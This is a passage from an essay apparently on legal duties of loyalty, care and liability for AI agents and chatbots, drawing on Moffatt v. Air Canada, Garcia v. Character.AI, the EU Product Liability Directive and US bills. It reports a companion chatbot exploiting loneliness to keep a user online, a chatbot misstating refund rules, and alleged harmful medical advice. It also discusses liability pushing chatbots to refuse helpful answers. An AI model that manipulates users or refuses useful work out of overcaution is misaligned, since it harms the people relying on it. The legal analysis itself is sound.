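| Honesty | Report every offer accurately | Don't invent a rival buyer |
| Loyalty | Get him a good price, whatever the provider would earn from another deal | None |

Loyalty to users can make agents more dangerous to everyone else. If lying to the student would earn Tomas another 50 euros, an agent loyal only to him would lie. A law that requires loyalty therefore also has to limit what an agent may do to other people.

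### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary must by law put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, proposed extending this idea to online companies. People depend on the skill of lawyers and doctors, can't easily check their work, and give them private information because these professionals encourage trust. Balkin (2015), in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, argued that many online services have a similar relationship with their users, although their duties might be narrower than a doctor's. He also hoped that treating companies as fiduciaries would let the US government protect privacy without violating their free speech rights.

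In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2020) proposed that a company should have a duty to act in the best interests of people who expose their data or online experiences to it, to the extent of that exposure. The duty would mainly forbid companies to design products or process data in ways that conflict with those interests. For example, Nora's companion chatbot couldn't use information about her loneliness to stop her from logging off. Richards and Hartzog chose loyalty because they think the usual approach of notice and choice has failed, not least because companies can use what they know about people to steer their choices.

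In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen reject Balkin's proposal. They object that Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of its users. They also argue that the duty would leave Facebook's business model intact, and that as long as only advertisers pay the company, it has little economic reason to put users first. Finally, they fear that a weak duty would distract lawmakers from the market power of the largest platforms.

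The corporate law scholar Andrew Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that the duties don't conflict. Under Delaware law, directors must pursue profit within the law, and they can be personally liable if they deliberately break it, even if the company gains. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to obey it just as they obey tax law. Tuch adds that asset managers also have strong incentives to serve themselves, which is a reason to impose fiduciary duties on them.

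Tuch's answer about directors is convincing, but it doesn't remove the incentive. A company that earns money from disloyalty will interpret its duty as narrowly as it can, and Tuch admits that the effect on business models depends on what the duty contains. Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* that Delaware's existing law already requires directors to look after the data their company depends on. But directors owe that duty to the company, so it doesn't give Tomas or Nora a claim.

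Some of Khan and Pozen's objections apply less strongly to AI agents than to Facebook. They pointed out that a social network doesn't exercise professional judgement for each user, and that it could work without most of the data it collects. Tomas's assistant does make judgements for him, and it can't move his clinic appointment without seeing his calendar. If he pays for it, the provider has a reason to serve him well. Commissions bring back the conflict of interest, so a duty of loyalty for shopping agents would have to restrict commissions. Telling Tomas about the commission might not be enough, since advisers in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed.

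### Lessons from agency law

Agency law already imposes a duty of loyalty on people who act for others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines how much of that law could work for software. Its example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. This instruction leaves unclear which methods the user has authorised, when the agent should ask for permission, and what it must report. The agent also knows far more than the user about what it is doing, so the user would find disloyalty hard to notice.

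People usually keep human agents loyal with well-designed pay, supervision and the threat of a lawsuit. Kolt doubts that these methods will work as well for AI agents that act very quickly, on a huge scale and for reasons nobody can interpret. Tomas, for example, can't dock his AI assistant's pay or sue it. Kolt therefore wants new legal and technical infrastructure that makes agents' actions visible and settles who is liable for them.

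*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) advises against applying agency law directly to software. It instead treats the law as a list of harms that designers should prevent, such as an agent that exceeds its authority or leaves third parties unsure whom they are dealing with. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests using principles from agency law when training models. Such training might make Tomas's assistant more loyal, but it wouldn't compensate him when the training failed. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that most of this work relies on the common law of countries such as the United States and England. Most EU countries have civil law systems instead.

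### The airline chatbot

Existing law can make a company pay for a chatbot's mistakes. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded requests made after the trip.

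In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia, Moffatt won. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which had five elements:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
- The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
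- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

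The parties accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, so Moffatt would have learned nothing new from a notice that the chatbot was an AI. Nor would the notice have corrected the 90-day rule. The duty of care helped Moffatt because it concerned the accuracy of the answer. The complaint may also have helped later customers, since an Air Canada employee wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

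Even with a screenshot, however, Moffatt waited 15 months from the first flight to the decision. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. It also leaves open whether contract terms could have protected the airline, because Air Canada relied on its terms but never produced them.

### Garcia and later cases

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge declined to rule at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

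The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict, and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the filings did not include the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026).

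*Garcia* therefore shows that claims that a chatbot caused a death, or was a defective product, can survive a company's first attempt to have them dismissed. It doesn't establish that either claim is true of Character.AI. If that first attempt fails, the company faces having to hand over internal documents and explain its design to a jury, which gives it a reason to settle and perhaps to change the product.

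Newer suits against OpenAI apply the same theories to a general-purpose assistant. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Others concern medical advice. One family alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the epilepsy drug that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). No court has tested these allegations.

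### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so victims don't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

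The directive makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Nora could claim under it if a companion chatbot's design caused her to develop diagnosed depression, but not for loneliness or wasted evenings. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it won't help if Tomas's agent buys the wrong shoes. It is unclear how the directive treats bad advice. It counts software as a product but not information, so a company may argue that a wrong answer about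 medicine is only information.

AI products already on the market stay under the old rules unless their makers substantially modify them. People who lose only money because of a careless AI agent must rely on contract, consumer law and national rules on negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some of those negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

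### Liability bills in the United States

The main US proposal is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. According to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, it would make developers liable for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Individuals and state and federal attorneys general could sue within four years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. BillTrack50 lists no action on the bill since it was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced.

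Other proposals are narrower or less advanced. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That change matters for people like Ana, who have no contract with the developer of the agent that calls them. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy deals with hacking by AI agents (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Senators have also discussed a "duty of care" for AI developers, but Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a power for the commerce secretary to demand proof of safety measures, which would not obviously give an individual a claim.

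None of these proposals has become law, so Americans depend mostly on state law. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that state tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) is flexible enough to deal with AI agents. He also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Since January 2026, defendants in California can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

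### Can a disclosure become a shield?

A company that has told its users they are talking to an AI may argue that those users accepted the risk. Character.AI told users, in a message above its chats, that everything the characters said was made up. In November 2025, OpenAI responded to a suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine partly by citing its terms of use, in which it tells people not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth.

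A warning helped OpenAI win a defamation case brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that its answers could be wrong. Walters himself had received no warning. The case may not affect lawsuits over injuries, because the journalist hadn't believed the accusation and defamation law depends on how a reader would understand a statement.

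The words "this is an AI" should be a much weaker defence. People normally accept a legal risk only if they understand that particular risk and choose to take it. A 14-year-old doesn't learn from the disclosure that a companion may draw him away from his family, and Moffatt wouldn't learn from it that the refund rule is wrong. A specific warning, such as "this assistant often misstates refund rules", would give the company a better argument that relying on the answer was unreasonable, but it would also be close to an admission that the company knew about the problem and didn't fix it.

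EU product liability law largely prevents companies from using disclosure to avoid liability. Companies can't exclude their liability by contract, and according to the recitals of the new directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", but it is only a bill.

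Lawmakers could remove much of the danger by adding a sentence to every disclosure statute saying that giving the notice is not a defence to any other claim. California's BOT Act comes close, because its notice protects a company only against claims under the Act itself. Without such a sentence, a disclosure rule could leave some people worse off, since the notice might not prevent the harm and might make it harder to win compensation afterwards.

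### Why duties are hard to enforce

Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. Suppose that 200 in every 100,000 people like Nora would need treatment for severe depression in a given year, and that a badly designed companion raises this to 300 (both numbers are invented). The companion then causes 100 of the 300 cases, but nobody can tell which, so the probability that it caused any given patient's depression is one in three. If a court had only these statistics and required each patient to prove that the companion more likely than not caused their depression, it would reject all 300 claims, and the company would pay nothing for the 100 people it harmed. Chat logs may provide more evidence about a particular person, which is why the EU's rules on disclosing evidence matter.

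Open-ended standards are another difficulty. The AI LEAD Act would hold developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" (quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025), and nobody yet knows how much testing of a chatbot is reasonable. Supporters of the bill reply that the law has long applied product liability to everything from car brakes to aspirin (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*). They have a point, but courts took many years and accidents to work out what counts as safe brakes, and an AI product may change every few months.

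Loyalty is even vaguer. In the full version of *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), Richards and Hartzog ask whether loyalty means obeying people or deciding in their best interests. If Nora wants to keep talking at two in the morning, an obedient companion would continue, while one that considered her interests might suggest sleep. A company that decides this for her could become as paternalistic as a law with a two-hour limit. In *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (2022), Hartzog and Richards respond to the charge of vagueness by proposing specific rules for five areas, including personalisation and attempts to influence people. A rule that a companion may not use a user's fear of loneliness to keep her online would be much easier to apply than "be loyal", and wouldn't require anyone to decide how long she should stay up.

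Lawsuits are also slow and expensive. *Garcia* lasted about 15 months and ended before trial. Few lawyers would take a case over 1,200 euros, so people with small losses need small claims courts, group actions or a regulator.

Liability can also make products too cautious. A company may have to pay if its chatbot gives a parent bad advice about a child's fever, but it pays nothing if the chatbot refuses to answer and the parent can't reach a doctor. The company may therefore be safest having the chatbot refuse, even where its answers would help more people than they harmed. Reason argues that the AI LEAD Act and a related bill would set back American AI and the economy. Courts could reduce the problem by comparing the chatbot's answers with what people would otherwise have relied on, instead of treating every error as a failure of care.

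### What the seller owes Ana

The agent that phones Ana works for the seller, and the seller doesn't owe her loyalty just because the agent sounds friendly. She can't expect the agent to look for a cheaper plan from a competitor. But the seller should take reasonable care that what the agent tells her is true.

If the agent says that the plan covers burst pipes and it doesn't, Ana has a claim much like Moffatt's. Her damages would be the 1,200 euros she paid minus what the plan was worth, so if similar plans without that cover sell for 700 euros, she would get back 500. She would have to prove what the agent said, and unlike Moffatt she has no screenshot. A rule that made sellers keep recordings of AI sales calls and give customers a copy would help her more than a stricter standard of care.

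The claim is weaker if everything the agent said was true and Ana already has the same cover. An ordinary duty of care may not require a seller to ask about existing cover. If the plan counts as insurance, however, EU law already requires the seller to find out what she needs, offer only contracts that fit, and act in her best interests. An agent could easily ask, "Does your home insurance cover repairs?" before quoting a price. Lawmakers could extend these requirements to repair plans that are not legally insurance.

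Loyalty would matter if Ana had her own agent to screen her calls. With access to her insurance policy, the agent could tell her she was already covered for most of what the seller was offering. Its provider would owe her loyalty, so the provider couldn't take 100 euros from the repair company to put the call through without comment. The provider would also have to protect what she told the agent. Balkin argues that duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty should "run with the data", in the words of an abstract reposted under the heading *Fiduciaries* (2020). So if Ana's agent told another company that she is in hospital every Tuesday, that company would have to protect the information too.
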